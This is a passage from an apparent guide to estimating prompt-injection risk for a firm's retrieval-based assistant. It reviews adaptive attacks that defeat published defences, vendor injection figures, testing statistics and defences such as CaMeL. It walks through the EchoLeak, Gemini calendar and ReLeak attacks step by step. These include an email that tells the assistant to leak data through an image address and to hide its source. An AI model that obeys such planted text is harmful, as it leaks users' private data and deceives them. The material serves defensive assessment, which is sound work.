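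The researchers tested probes on eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, using attacks, tasks and developer instructions that were not in the training data. They measured the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen exposed case above a randomly chosen clean one; random guessing would give 0.5. The best probe for each model reached between 0.93 and 0.98, so the models carry usable information about an injection even when they follow it.

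Dong and colleagues turned this into a defence. When the probe's score is high, software starts the model's reasoning with a short reminder about injections. On difficult test cases, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. The probes also remained effective against texts that a program had rewritten until the model obeyed them. However, that program selected texts only for controlling the model, so an attacker who also optimised for fooling the probe might do better. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest, detectors of this general type missed many of the emails that made the model act.

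### When the attacker adapts

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, often ones published before the defence existed. An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds. Attack success rates in static and adaptive tests can differ by almost 100 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues adaptively attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

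In each of their automated attacks, a program proposes some texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results, and uses the best texts to propose the next batch. In some versions, the program is a language model that learns from the scores. The researchers also ran a contest with over 500 human participants.

Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks and matter less here. The other ten target prompt injection:

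| Defence | Type | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Marking | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Input classifier | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Input classifier | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Input classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Input classifier | 71% |
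| Data Sentinel | Hidden test of the input | Every case tested |
| MELON | Second run to compare actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

Static attacks, which are not adapted to the defence, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two marking defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a small secret task and checks whether the input disrupts it. It originally missed almost no attacks. MELON runs the model again without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model still takes the same actions.

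Nasr and colleagues used different tasks for different defences, so the table doesn't show that PIGuard is better than StruQ. The 95% figure isn't a value of F for the firm's mailbox either, because it comes from attackers who had plenty of computing power and could see the result of every attempt and, for the classifiers, the detector's confidence score. A stranger who emails the firm may see none of this, but he may not need to. If the firm uses a well-known model with a published defence, he can build a copy and practise on that.

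Practising attacks against a defence also takes less skill than it did. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes tests in which AI coding assistants read the code of three defences, including Data Sentinel and MELON, worked out their hidden assumptions and wrote attacks to match. Success rates rose by up to 50–60%. This separate test partly confirms that Data Sentinel and MELON are weak against an attacker who knows how they work. Nasr and colleagues' result also fits an earlier one in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, where Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed eight defences with success rates consistently above 50%.

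People still did better than automated search when Nasr and colleagues compared them on a subset of scenarios. The search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together found an attack for every scenario. Because the human result combines many people's attempts, one person working alone would presumably have succeeded less often.

Guo and Wei's benchmark also includes a test they call adaptive, with much milder results. On 2,350 real web pages, switching from the original injections to an adaptive set raised the success rate from 22.7% to 28.9% without added defences, and from 4.3% to 5.4% with all three defences. Their attackers mostly reworded the instructions, and Guo and Wei leave attackers who know the full prompt to future work. "Adaptive" can therefore mean anything from a second set of wordings to thousands of scored attempts against one defence, so an assessor should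 check which kind of test produced a figure before using it.

The amount of feedback an attacker gets matters even in a short exchange. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let an attacking model see each response and change its approach, while the defending model started afresh every time. On the attacker's first turn, before it had seen any response, 0% to 1% of attacks succeeded, so a test limited to that turn would have made the defending models look almost immune.

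Nasr and colleagues think that training can make a model robust if it generates new attacks as the model learns, but only against the kinds of attack it generates. GPT-Red seems close to this. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This is impressive, but GPT-5.6 Sol trained against GPT-Red, so the result doesn't show how it would fare against an attacker who uses different methods. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in weaker defences such as classifiers, which stop unsophisticated attackers. Those attackers may well send most of the firm's malicious email.

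### Figures for current models

Most models in the studies so far are small or old. Developers publish figures for newer ones, mainly for agents that use tools. Each figure depends on the setting it was measured in, so rows from different tests in this table can't be ranked against each other.

| Model | Setting | Tries | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
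| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, extended thinking on | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 1 | On by default | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 15 | On by default | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing the web, 129 scenarios | Unclear | On by default | 0% |
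| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 15 | Unclear | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Several benchmarks for developer tools and browsing | Unclear | Unclear | Under 3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's measure of indirect injection | Unclear | Unclear | About 2.9% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. Safeguards, which are protections the developer adds around the model, helped Opus 4.6 but did not come close to stopping a persistent attacker. For Opus 5, "on by default" is based on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, which states that its evaluations include safeguards unless otherwise noted. The browsing result comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which describes the model as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. A firm that connects the model to its mailbox through its own software may not have all of those protections.

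The benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company, allows a fairer comparison because the models face the same test. Schneier on Security reproduces Anthropic's account of the attack success rates within 15 tries. The rate was 2.6% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5. The best model from another developer, Muse Spark, was at 16.5%. GPT-5.5 was at 20.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had barely improved on that. Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, and its own models do best in it, but the differences are large. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the external benchmark.

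*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in October. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Cross writes for a small news site, so an assessor should check the figures with OpenAI before relying on them. The gap between the direct and indirect rates is plausible, though, and the indirect rate is the relevant one for RAG.

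Google provides less evidence. Gavish says that Google runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with each defence on and then off, which is a good way to isolate what that defence contributes. He says that training has made attacks on Gemini less successful, but gives no rates. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, claims to be the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, other tests may have found none because their attacks were weaker.

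GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, on less than 3% of cases in several indirect benchmarks, and on 20.0% of Gray Swan's cases within 15 tries. These results needn't conflict. A 3% chance of failure on each of 15 independent tries would give a 37% chance of at least one failure. The 0.05% figure is the least useful for the mailbox assistant because it measures attacks typed by the user. Which of the other two to use depends on how many different texts one attacker is likely to get the model to read.

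## What harm a followed instruction can do

Suppose the heating firm's mailbox assistant reads a planted email with an instruction to send a customer's record to an outside address, and tries to follow it. If the assistant can't open customer records or has no way to send anything, the attempt fails. E, the probability that the harm occurs once the model has followed the text, therefore depends mostly on what the developers have connected to the model. L, the loss per harmful event, depends on those connections too, and on what staff do with the answers. The firm chooses the connections, so it has much more control over E than over F.

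### Four harms and what each one needs

| Harm | What the deployment must contain | Example at the heating firm |
|---|---|---|
| False or biased answer | A person or program that uses the answer | An engineer reads a wrong pressure setting |
| Exfiltration | Data the application can reach, and a way for it to get to an outsider | A stranger receives a customer's record |
| Unauthorised action | A tool that changes something, and the authority to use it | The assistant orders forty pumps |
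| Loss of service | Authority to delete or alter what the service needs, or just users who depend on the answers | The assistant deletes the price lists, or answers every question with nonsense |

A followed instruction can cause a false answer even if the application has no special capabilities, since every RAG application produces answers for someone to use. NVIDIA points out that an attacker could target particular topics or users, or flood the corpus to corrupt much of it. A biased answer can be harder to notice than a false one. If planted text makes the assistant recommend one supplier's pumps whenever several would do, each recommendation is defensible by itself.

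An injection can cause a mild or severe loss of service. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were meant to make a model produce garbage, which needs no tools and is usually obvious. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a severe case in an invented scenario, where an email activates a hidden rule and a company's AI agents delete its code, stored files and backups. Matsuoka found no public report of the whole scenario happening. An agent without write permission can't delete protected data, whatever the model outputs. But if the agent's account can change both the data and the backups, the company may be unable to restore anything.

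Some events fit two rows of the table. Emailing a customer's record to a stranger is an unauthorised action as well as exfiltration, and an assessor who enters it in both rows will count the loss twice. The simplest approach is to file each event under the loss it causes, which here is the disclosure of the record.

### Data theft needs reachable data and a way out

For exfiltration, E is itself a product:

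E = P(the model gets at the data) × P(the data gets out, given that the model has got at it).

If either probability is zero, so is E. Suppose four campaigns a year plant text in the mailbox, half of them are retrieved, and F is 100%, so the model follows two campaigns a year. The firm should then expect 1.2 thefts a year if E is 0.6, and none if the assistant can't send data out. The mailbox assistant has to read untrusted content, the third ingredient of Willison's lethal trifecta, so the firm has to remove either its access to private data or its ability to send data out.

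Reachable data and the routes by which it can leave are both harder to remove than they sound. Reachable data includes everything already in the context, such as the other retrieved passages and earlier parts of the conversation, so an assistant with no access to the customer database may still leak a customer's address from somebody's email. An application can also send data out through routes that nobody has recognized.

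### EchoLeak, step by step

The best-documented example of the harm a followed instruction can do is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software that answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is their own account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the public material without reproducing the attack.

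| Step | What happened | Safeguard that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside email | The attacker emailed an employee a message that looked like ordinary business correspondence | A classifier meant to catch injected instructions let it through |
| Retrieval | The employee asked Copilot a question, and the search returned the email along with internal material | The permission check passed, because the employee was entitled to read both |
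| Access to internal data | The model picked sensitive information out of its context and wrote it into a web address | Only employees could use Copilot, but it was an employee who had asked |
| Address in the answer | The answer contained the address | A filter that removes external links missed a less common way of writing them |
| Automatic loading | The address was marked as an image, so the browser requested it without a click | The browser's list of permitted sites included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request |

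The stolen data was part of the address, so the attacker could read it in the log of the server that received the request. The email also contained an instruction not to mention the email, so the answer gave the employee no hint that it was the source of the problem.

Journalists and researchers call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click anything. The employee still had to ask a question that retrieved the email. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, which would put R close to 1. Ravia says that Copilot retrieved the email in response to a question, and that his team wrote the email so that questions on various topics would retrieve it. His account is more likely to be right because he led the work, and it implies that R was high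 but below 1.

The last two steps belong to E. When the researchers had got past only the link filter, the theft still depended on the employee clicking a strange link. Loading the address as an image removed the need for a click, but the browser's list of permitted sites blocked the request until they found that a Teams service on the list would forward requests to any site. An operator who relies on such a list therefore has to know how every service on it handles requests.

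Reddy and Gujral write that the safeguards failed under modest pressure, but Goldman reports that Aim's team spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. E for a typical attacker was probably low before anyone had done that work, and it would have risen sharply if someone had published the method before Microsoft fixed the flaw.

Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw and that customers were unaffected. Microsoft also stated in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence that anyone had targeted a customer. Microsoft runs the service and was better placed than anyone else to look for signs of an attack, so its statement is stronger evidence than an absence of complaints.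 But Microsoft has an interest in reporting that no attacks occurred, and neither company has explained how it checked.

Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. It attempted a fix in April 2025, discovered further problems in May, and had finished by the time Aim published in June. Customers could do little in the meantime, because as far as Ravia knows, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. A firm that buys an assistant instead of building one takes on the vendor's E, and may only find out later what it was.

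### New exits from the same assistant

Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and Copilot has had several more since. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes a 2026 attack that began when the victim clicked a crafted link, so it didn't depend on planted text. As in EchoLeak, the data left in the address of an image, but this time through Bing's image search. Microsoft's record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-42824*, describes it as fully mitigated.

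Infosecurity Magazine reports that the three ReLeak flaws, which the former Aim team published in December 2026, each leaked data by a different route. In one, Bing fetched an image address that contained the data. In another, Copilot created an office document containing such an address, and Microsoft's own background software later opened it. In the third, Copilot ran code in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the network, and the researchers got data out anyway.

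Each exit worked without the other two, so closing two of them leaves E unchanged if an attacker knows all three. Exits therefore combine in the opposite way to layered safeguards, where each extra layer can only help. Closing every known exit is a good reason to lower E, but the history of Copilot is a reason not to set it to zero.

One practical way to measure E is to replace the model with a short script that always follows the planted instructions. The assessor gives the script the same tools and display as the real application and records what reaches an outside server. Because the script never refuses, refusals can't make the result too low, and the result shows the effect of the application's connections alone. The test covers only the routes for sending data out that the assessor thought to try.

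### The Gemini calendar flaw

In January 2026, the security company Miggo published a flaw in Google's assistant, Gemini, that attackers could exploit without an outside address. According to The Hacker News, the attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with an instruction in its description. When the victim later asked Gemini a harmless question about the day's schedule, Gemini read the description along with the other entries. It summarised the victim's meetings, including private ones, wrote the summary into a new calendar event, and gave the victim a normal-looking reply.

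Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary in it without the data leaving Google Calendar. A filter on links and images might have stopped EchoLeak, but it would have made no difference here, because the leak depended on who could read what the assistant wrote.

The flaw also shows that E can vary between customers who use the same model. If a company's settings hid new events from outsiders, the attacker would learn nothing even if Gemini followed the instruction completely. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* explains that input filters did not help because Miggo's instruction was something a user might plausibly ask for, and was harmful only because of the tools Gemini could use. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

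The Hacker News also quotes a more general warning from Praetorian, another security company, that any field, log, database entry or file an LLM can write to may become an exit. At the heating firm, that would cover notes on a support ticket if the customer can see them, files in a folder shared with a supplier, and entries in a calendar contractors use. To find exits, an assessor should list everything the assistant can write to and who can read each item.

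### What makes the loss larger

Most of these attacks can steal only what the asking user has permission to access. In ReLeak, the attacker could get any emails, documents and financial information that the victim's account could open. Suppose 39 of the heating firm's staff can each reach 200 customer records and the finance director can reach 30,000. If everyone is equally likely to retrieve the planted text, the average loss is (39 × 200 + 30,000) / 40 = 945 records. But the loss would be 200 records 39 times in 40 and 30,000 the other time, so the average describes neither case. An assessor should estimate the director's loss separately, and may conclude that the director should use a more restricted assistant.

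Overshared files raise this limit for everyone. A salary spreadsheet may sit on the shared drive for years, open to all staff because somebody chose the wrong setting, and do no harm because few people know where it is. An assistant that searches the drive can find it for anyone who asks, or for an attacker whose text steers the search.

How much an attacker can steal depends heavily on whether they can steer the search. Ravia says EchoLeak could leak anything in Copilot's context, which included the chat history, the documents retrieved for the conversation and some preloaded details such as the user's name. That may be a few pages. If the planted text can start new searches, as in GeminiJack, the attacker can search for contracts or passwords and can steal almost everything the user can open.

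Some losses grow more than others as more users retrieve the same planted text. If a false price leads thirty engineers to each place a wrong order, the firm pays for thirty wrong orders. But if the text causes the application to send an attacker the same customer list in all thirty engineers' sessions, the loss is barely larger than from one session, because the attacker already has the list after the first.

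The harm also depends on how long an attack goes undetected. Suppose a planted price causes one wrong order a week, and each costs the firm £300. The firm loses £600 if somebody notices after two weeks and £7,800 if it takes half a year. Quick detection of a data theft can prevent the next one, though it doesn't get the data back. Attackers know this, and in both EchoLeak and the calendar attack the user got an answer that looked normal. David C advises logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as every tool call. He singles out failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several tries, and the failures may show up before an attack succeeds.

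How much staff rely on the assistant's answers affects both E and L. An engineer who opens the manual page it cites will catch most wrong settings. But an engineer who has found the assistant right for six months may have stopped checking, so good performance can make a successful injection more harmful.

### A worst-case rule for tools, and a case it misses

David C gives a simple way to judge impact when an LLM can call tools, which is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. The mailbox assistant can open customer records and send email, so in the worst case a stranger opens every record the assistant can reach and emails them all to himself. The developer can work this out without knowing F.

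The rule gives an upper limit on the damage the tools can do, which shouldn't be used as the average loss. A stranger with direct access could look around, correct mistakes and try again later, while an attacker who plants text may get only one attempt, written in advance without seeing how the application responds. The upper limit is still probably the right number for deciding whether to connect a tool.

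The manuals assistant can only search and display text, but an engineer who uses a wrong pressure setting it displays could damage a boiler or injure a customer. The rule, taken literally, leaves out this harm. It puts the impact near zero because a stranger with direct access to the assistant's search could only read some boiler manuals.

David C calls the problem "particularly critical" when a system uses tools, so he doesn't claim that systems without them are safe. The rule can be extended by counting the reader as one of the tools. For the manuals assistant, this means asking what the worst outcome would be if an attacker could show an engineer any sentence, in the firm's name, while she is setting a boiler. The extended rule also covers NVIDIA's example of a dangerous dose of medicine and any system that feeds the model's answers straight into another program.

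E for this harm is the probability that somebody acts on the wrong answer. Suppose ten engineers see the false setting and each has a 90% chance of checking it against the plate on the boiler. If they check independently, the probability that at least one doesn't is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. If they share the same habits because the same person trained them, the probability is closer to 10%. Either way, E is well above zero even though the assistant can only display text.

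### Controls that work even when the model obeys

The limits in ordinary code that David C recommends come at a price, because they take away some of what makes the assistant useful.

David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that an LLM's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. A stranger can't open the firm's customer records, so an assistant that has read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. To apply the rule, the software checks who wrote each retrieved passage and switches off the sensitive tools if any author is an outsider. The tools have to stay off for the rest of the conversation because the outsider's text remains in the context.

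This rule can make the assistant much less useful. If outsiders wrote 10% of the passages that the search returns, and the assistant reads five passages per question, it would lose its tools on about 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of questions. (The share would be lower if outsiders' passages cluster on the same questions.) The rule would disrupt a mailbox assistant most, because much of its job is looking up a customer's record while answering that customer's email. An attacker could also send harmless emails on popular topics to switch off the tools for everyone who asked about them.

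The firm can instead keep the tools and exclude text written by outsiders. Reddy and Gujral suggest answering from internal sources by default and including external ones only when the user asks for them. They report that Microsoft's patches for EchoLeak introduced such an option, and note that Copilot may then miss relevant information. That seems a small loss for an engineer asking about a boiler's history, but an engineer asking whether a supplier has replied needs the external text.

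**Blocking external links and images** by showing only plain text leaves the browser nothing to load. Staff lose diagrams from supplier websites and have to copy addresses by hand, a mild inconvenience for most firms. A firm that needs some images can allow only those on its own server. Reddy and Gujral expect that a strict policy on what the browser may load would stop the automatic request in EchoLeak, but their assessment is theoretical. The same policy would not have stopped data from leaving by the document and sandbox routes in ReLeak or the calendar route in Gemini, and it does not prevent false answers.

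If a person must approve each outgoing email, planted text can't cause one to be sent without review. Suppose the assistant drafts 200 emails a week and each takes half a minute to check. The checking takes 100 minutes a week, and if two drafts a year are malicious, the person reviews about 5,200 emails for each malicious one. Few people would keep reading carefully. Approval works better for rare and serious actions, such as a payment to a new account.

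The person approving an action also has to see what it will really do. The Hacker News reports that a flaw in Cursor, a programming tool, let attackers run their own code through harmless-looking commands the user had approved. Approval also protects only the exit routes that require it. In EchoLeak, the browser loaded the image without asking anyone.

### Separating the planner from the reader

Splitting the work between two models is one way to supply the boundary that a single model lacks. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern, and Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich built on it in CaMeL, published in 2025. David C recommends their paper and *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025), which describes architectures for different situations.

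*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, explains how the original system works. A planning model receives the user's request but no retrieved text, and writes a short program that lists the steps of the task. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text. It has no tools and only returns values such as a price or a date. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It tags each value with its source and checks the tags against the firm's policies before every tool call.

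Suppose an engineer asks the assistant to send Pat the price in the supplier's latest email. The planning model writes a program that finds the email, has the quarantined model extract the price, and sends the result to Pat. Planted text in the email can make the quarantined model return the wrong price. It can't add a step that opens a customer's record, because the program was complete before any model read the email, and it can't change the recipient, because Pat's name came from the engineer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes more generally that this pattern protects the sequence of actions but doesn't by itself guarantee that the data is right.

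The tags can prevent leaks that require no step beyond those the program already planned. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses such designs with formal proofs. In one example without tags, an injection makes the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply, and the program then sends the reply as planned. With tags, the interpreter can detect the private material in the reply and refuse to send it.

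Data can also leak through the choice of steps. If a program sends an email when a note says "yes" and does nothing when it says "no", whoever receives the email learns what the note said, even though the program copied nothing from it. Each such choice reveals at most one bit, but twenty can reveal a six-digit code, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. The same study finds that tags that follow only the data don't protect every program. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to close this gap, but the study doesn't model that mode.

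Limited evidence suggests that CaMeL improves security without much loss of usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) cites tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for tool-using agents, in which CaMeL was substantially more secure than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and a tool filter, with a "comparatively modest" loss of usefulness. The security result is easy to believe because CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on how an attack is worded. The usefulness result is harder to generalize because it depends on what people ask for. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* identifies tasks that a system with strict separation can't do because the untrusted text specifies the steps. An example is "Do what the supplier's email asks", and people do make requests like this.

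Developers can loosen the separation to recover some of these tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that these relaxations are what a reviewer should examine. One example it gives is FIDES, a similar system with an option to let through values that have few possibilities, such as yes or no, because their influence is limited. Such a value can still do harm if it decides whether a payment goes ahead. FIDES's developers left the option off in their own evaluation.

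Published tests may also understate the burden on users. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), some of these designs ask the user to authorise the use of untrusted data, but work on them has mostly measured their drawbacks by the share of tasks the agent completes. Two systems can complete the same number of tasks while one interrupts the user far more often. The heating firm could run a month of past requests through a trial version and count both the failed tasks and how often it questions the engineers.

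## Why the probability is hard to estimate

By this point an assessor has a way to measure R, some test results for F, a list of exits for E and very little for A. A sceptic could argue that the firm should give no probability at all, because multiplying these would produce a number that looks like a measurement but isn't one. Tests of the model are too small to show a low rate, and even a huge test wouldn't give a frequency, because attackers choose what to send. Records of past attacks are too incomplete to provide one either. The application changes before anyone can collect better evidence, and experts who rely on judgement instead disagree.

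These premises are all at least partly true, but most of them are better reasons to give a wide range, or to specify which attacker the estimate applies to, than to give no estimate.

### What a clean test rules out

If a model follows planted text with probability p, the chance that it follows none of n independent texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

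When none of n test attacks succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were above the bound, a test with no successes would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. A small follow-up test by Zhou and colleagues found 0 successes in 104 cases, which gives a bound of 2.8%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives bounds of 0.57% for 520 cases with no successes and 0.14% for 2,100.

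The usual formula for error bars fails when a test records no successful attacks. It takes the standard error as √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the measured rate and n is the number of test cases, so the error bar has zero width, as if the test had proved the attack impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the formula also understates uncertainty in less extreme cases. In their simulations of 100-case tests, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, both easy to compute with standard software.

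The simplest Bayesian estimate starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s successes in n cases, the mean of the updated distribution is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.9% for 0 in 104. This is a more sensible input to the chain than zero, although the starting assumption is probably too pessimistic for a recent model with a good record elsewhere.

Small tests are much better at ruling out high failure rates than at confirming low ones. Suppose an assessor is deciding between a true rate of 1% and one of 0.5%. By Kaur's formula, 520 cases without a failure multiply the odds in favor of the lower rate by about 14. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.3. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass the 520-case test without a failure 59% of the time, and a tester would need about 3,000 cases to bring that chance below 5%.

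Comparing two versions takes even more cases. Kaur estimates that a tester needs about 3,700 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 1% to 0.5%. If a firm tries a new filter on 200 cases and successful attacks fall from two to one, it has learned almost nothing about the filter.

Many decisions don't depend on whether F is 0.1% or 0.05%, so this premise matters less than it seems to. A firm that would accept anything under 3% can stop testing after about a hundred cases with no successful injection, provided the cases are independent and resemble what attackers would send. Running a few thousand cases is also cheap compared with a drug trial of the same size, but attack texts that really differ from each other are scarce.

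### When a hundred cases are really ten

A tester who writes ten attacks and tries each one on ten questions gets 100 results. If each attack either works on every question or on none, the tester has only ten observations, and a clean result leaves an upper bound of 26% instead of 3%. Most tests fall somewhere between. The usual correction is the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases they are worth. With ten cases to a group and a ρ of only 0.1, 100 cases are worth about 53. With 25 to a group, they are worth about 29.

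Kaur warns that this is an approximation and that a formal bound should model the dependence directly. When no attack succeeds in a test, ρ can't be estimated because every result is the same. The tester can use a value from a similar test in which some attacks worked, perhaps one on a version without defences, or report results for both extremes of ρ.

Test questions often come in related groups, and ignoring this can make an estimate look much more precise than it is. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) computed standard errors for three ordinary benchmarks with and without accounting for such groups. Accounting for them made the standard errors 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so a threefold increase means the benchmark is only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions.

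*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, estimates the uncertainty in its attack success rate by resampling its 90 cases 10,000 times, keeping the variants of each case together, and measuring how much the rate varies. This works well when some attacks have succeeded. If none have, every resample also has a success rate of zero, so the confidence interval has zero width.

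Testing the same text again helps less than testing a new one. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, running every question twice cuts the variance of the average by a third, and even unlimited runs can't cut it by more than two thirds. Repeats are still needed to learn whether a text works sometimes or always, which affects the risk from many exposures. Published results often don't give enough detail to make any of these corrections. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so a reader can't work out the rate per response, which is the rate users would experience.

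### Attackers choose what to send

A larger test reduces the uncertainty in the success rate for the texts it includes, but it doesn't reduce the difference between those texts and the ones an attacker will send. If a model always obeys injected instructions in one particular phrasing and no others, a tester who hasn't thought of that phrasing will measure a success rate of zero however many cases he runs, even though an attacker who has found it will succeed every time. Kaur shows formally that, without some assumption linking the test to real use, a test with no successful injections puts no upper limit on the success rate in real use.

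*Learning to Inject* (2026) shows how much the wording of an injection matters. On the same 949 combinations of a user's task and a planted task, the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash followed one stock wording 0.5% of the time (95% interval 0.2% to 1.2%) and another 23.6% of the time (21% to 26%). Each interval is correct for its own wording but doesn't reflect the variation between wordings. A tester also can't rely on the wording that worked best on one model, because that wording did slightly worse than the plainest one on GPT-5-nano.

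The choice of test set can matter as much for a larger model. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that GPT-5 followed at most 0.2% of injections on standard agent benchmarks. When they replayed emails that people had written for their contest, it followed 22.8%, although nobody had adapted the emails to GPT-5.

So there is no single success rate. A firm can still ask how often a certain kind of attacker would succeed with a certain amount of effort. The contest has unusually good data on effort. The table covers one of its tasks, in which the attacker had to write an email that the system would retrieve and that would then make the assistant send out a figure from another email.

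| Defence | Teams that eventually beat it | Average submissions before a team's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 55 |
| Detector reading the model's activations | 44% | 165 |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 535 |

The shares were measured with GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, as the assistant. The averages count only teams that succeeded, and the standard deviations are larger than the averages, so some teams needed far more tries than others. Teams also had feedback that a stranger would probably lack.

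Even so, the assessor can reason from how much effort an attacker is likely to make. A casual attacker who sends three emails and gives up would probably have failed against any of these defences. A determined one might practise on a copy of the system, in which case the high success rates that Nasr and colleagues got with adaptive attacks are the better guide. The firm can put casual and determined attackers in separate chains, each with its own F. This moves much of the uncertainty out of F, where a single average would hide it, and into A, because somebody still has to estimate how many attackers of each kind there are.

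Testing against a determined attacker produces few cases. When an expert makes a hundred attempts, each informed by the last, Kaur counts them as one trial because they aren't independent. Ten failed campaigns by skilled testers would therefore leave an upper bound of 26% on the chance that the next one succeeds. A failed campaign can still be strong evidence if the testers are good. Suppose they would succeed against a weak system 90% of the time and against a sound one 10% of the time. One failure then multiplies the odds that the system is sound by 9, since (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 9. If they would succeed against the sound system 85% of the time, one failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

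These rates are illustrative, but a firm can roughly estimate its own by asking the testers to attack a copy of the assistant with the defences switched off. If they fail there too, their failure against the real assistant is little evidence that it is secure.

### What records of past attacks leave out

Insurers estimate burglary by counting burglaries. For prompt injection, the public records mostly count other things.

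Researchers' disclosures over-represent widely used products, because skilled teams look for flaws in products they consider worth their time. Aim's researchers spent about three months on Microsoft 365 Copilot, and a heating firm's assistant is unlikely to get that much attention. Disclosures also over-represent dramatic results, because a silent theft of company data makes a better demonstration than an assistant that slightly favours one brand of pump.

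CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each listed flaw in a product its own number. It doesn't count attacks. EchoLeak has one CVE record regardless of how often, if ever, criminals have used the flaw. An application that a firm builds for its own use normally has no CVE record, however often people attack it. If the number of records about prompt injection doubles next year, the only reason may be that more researchers are looking for such flaws.

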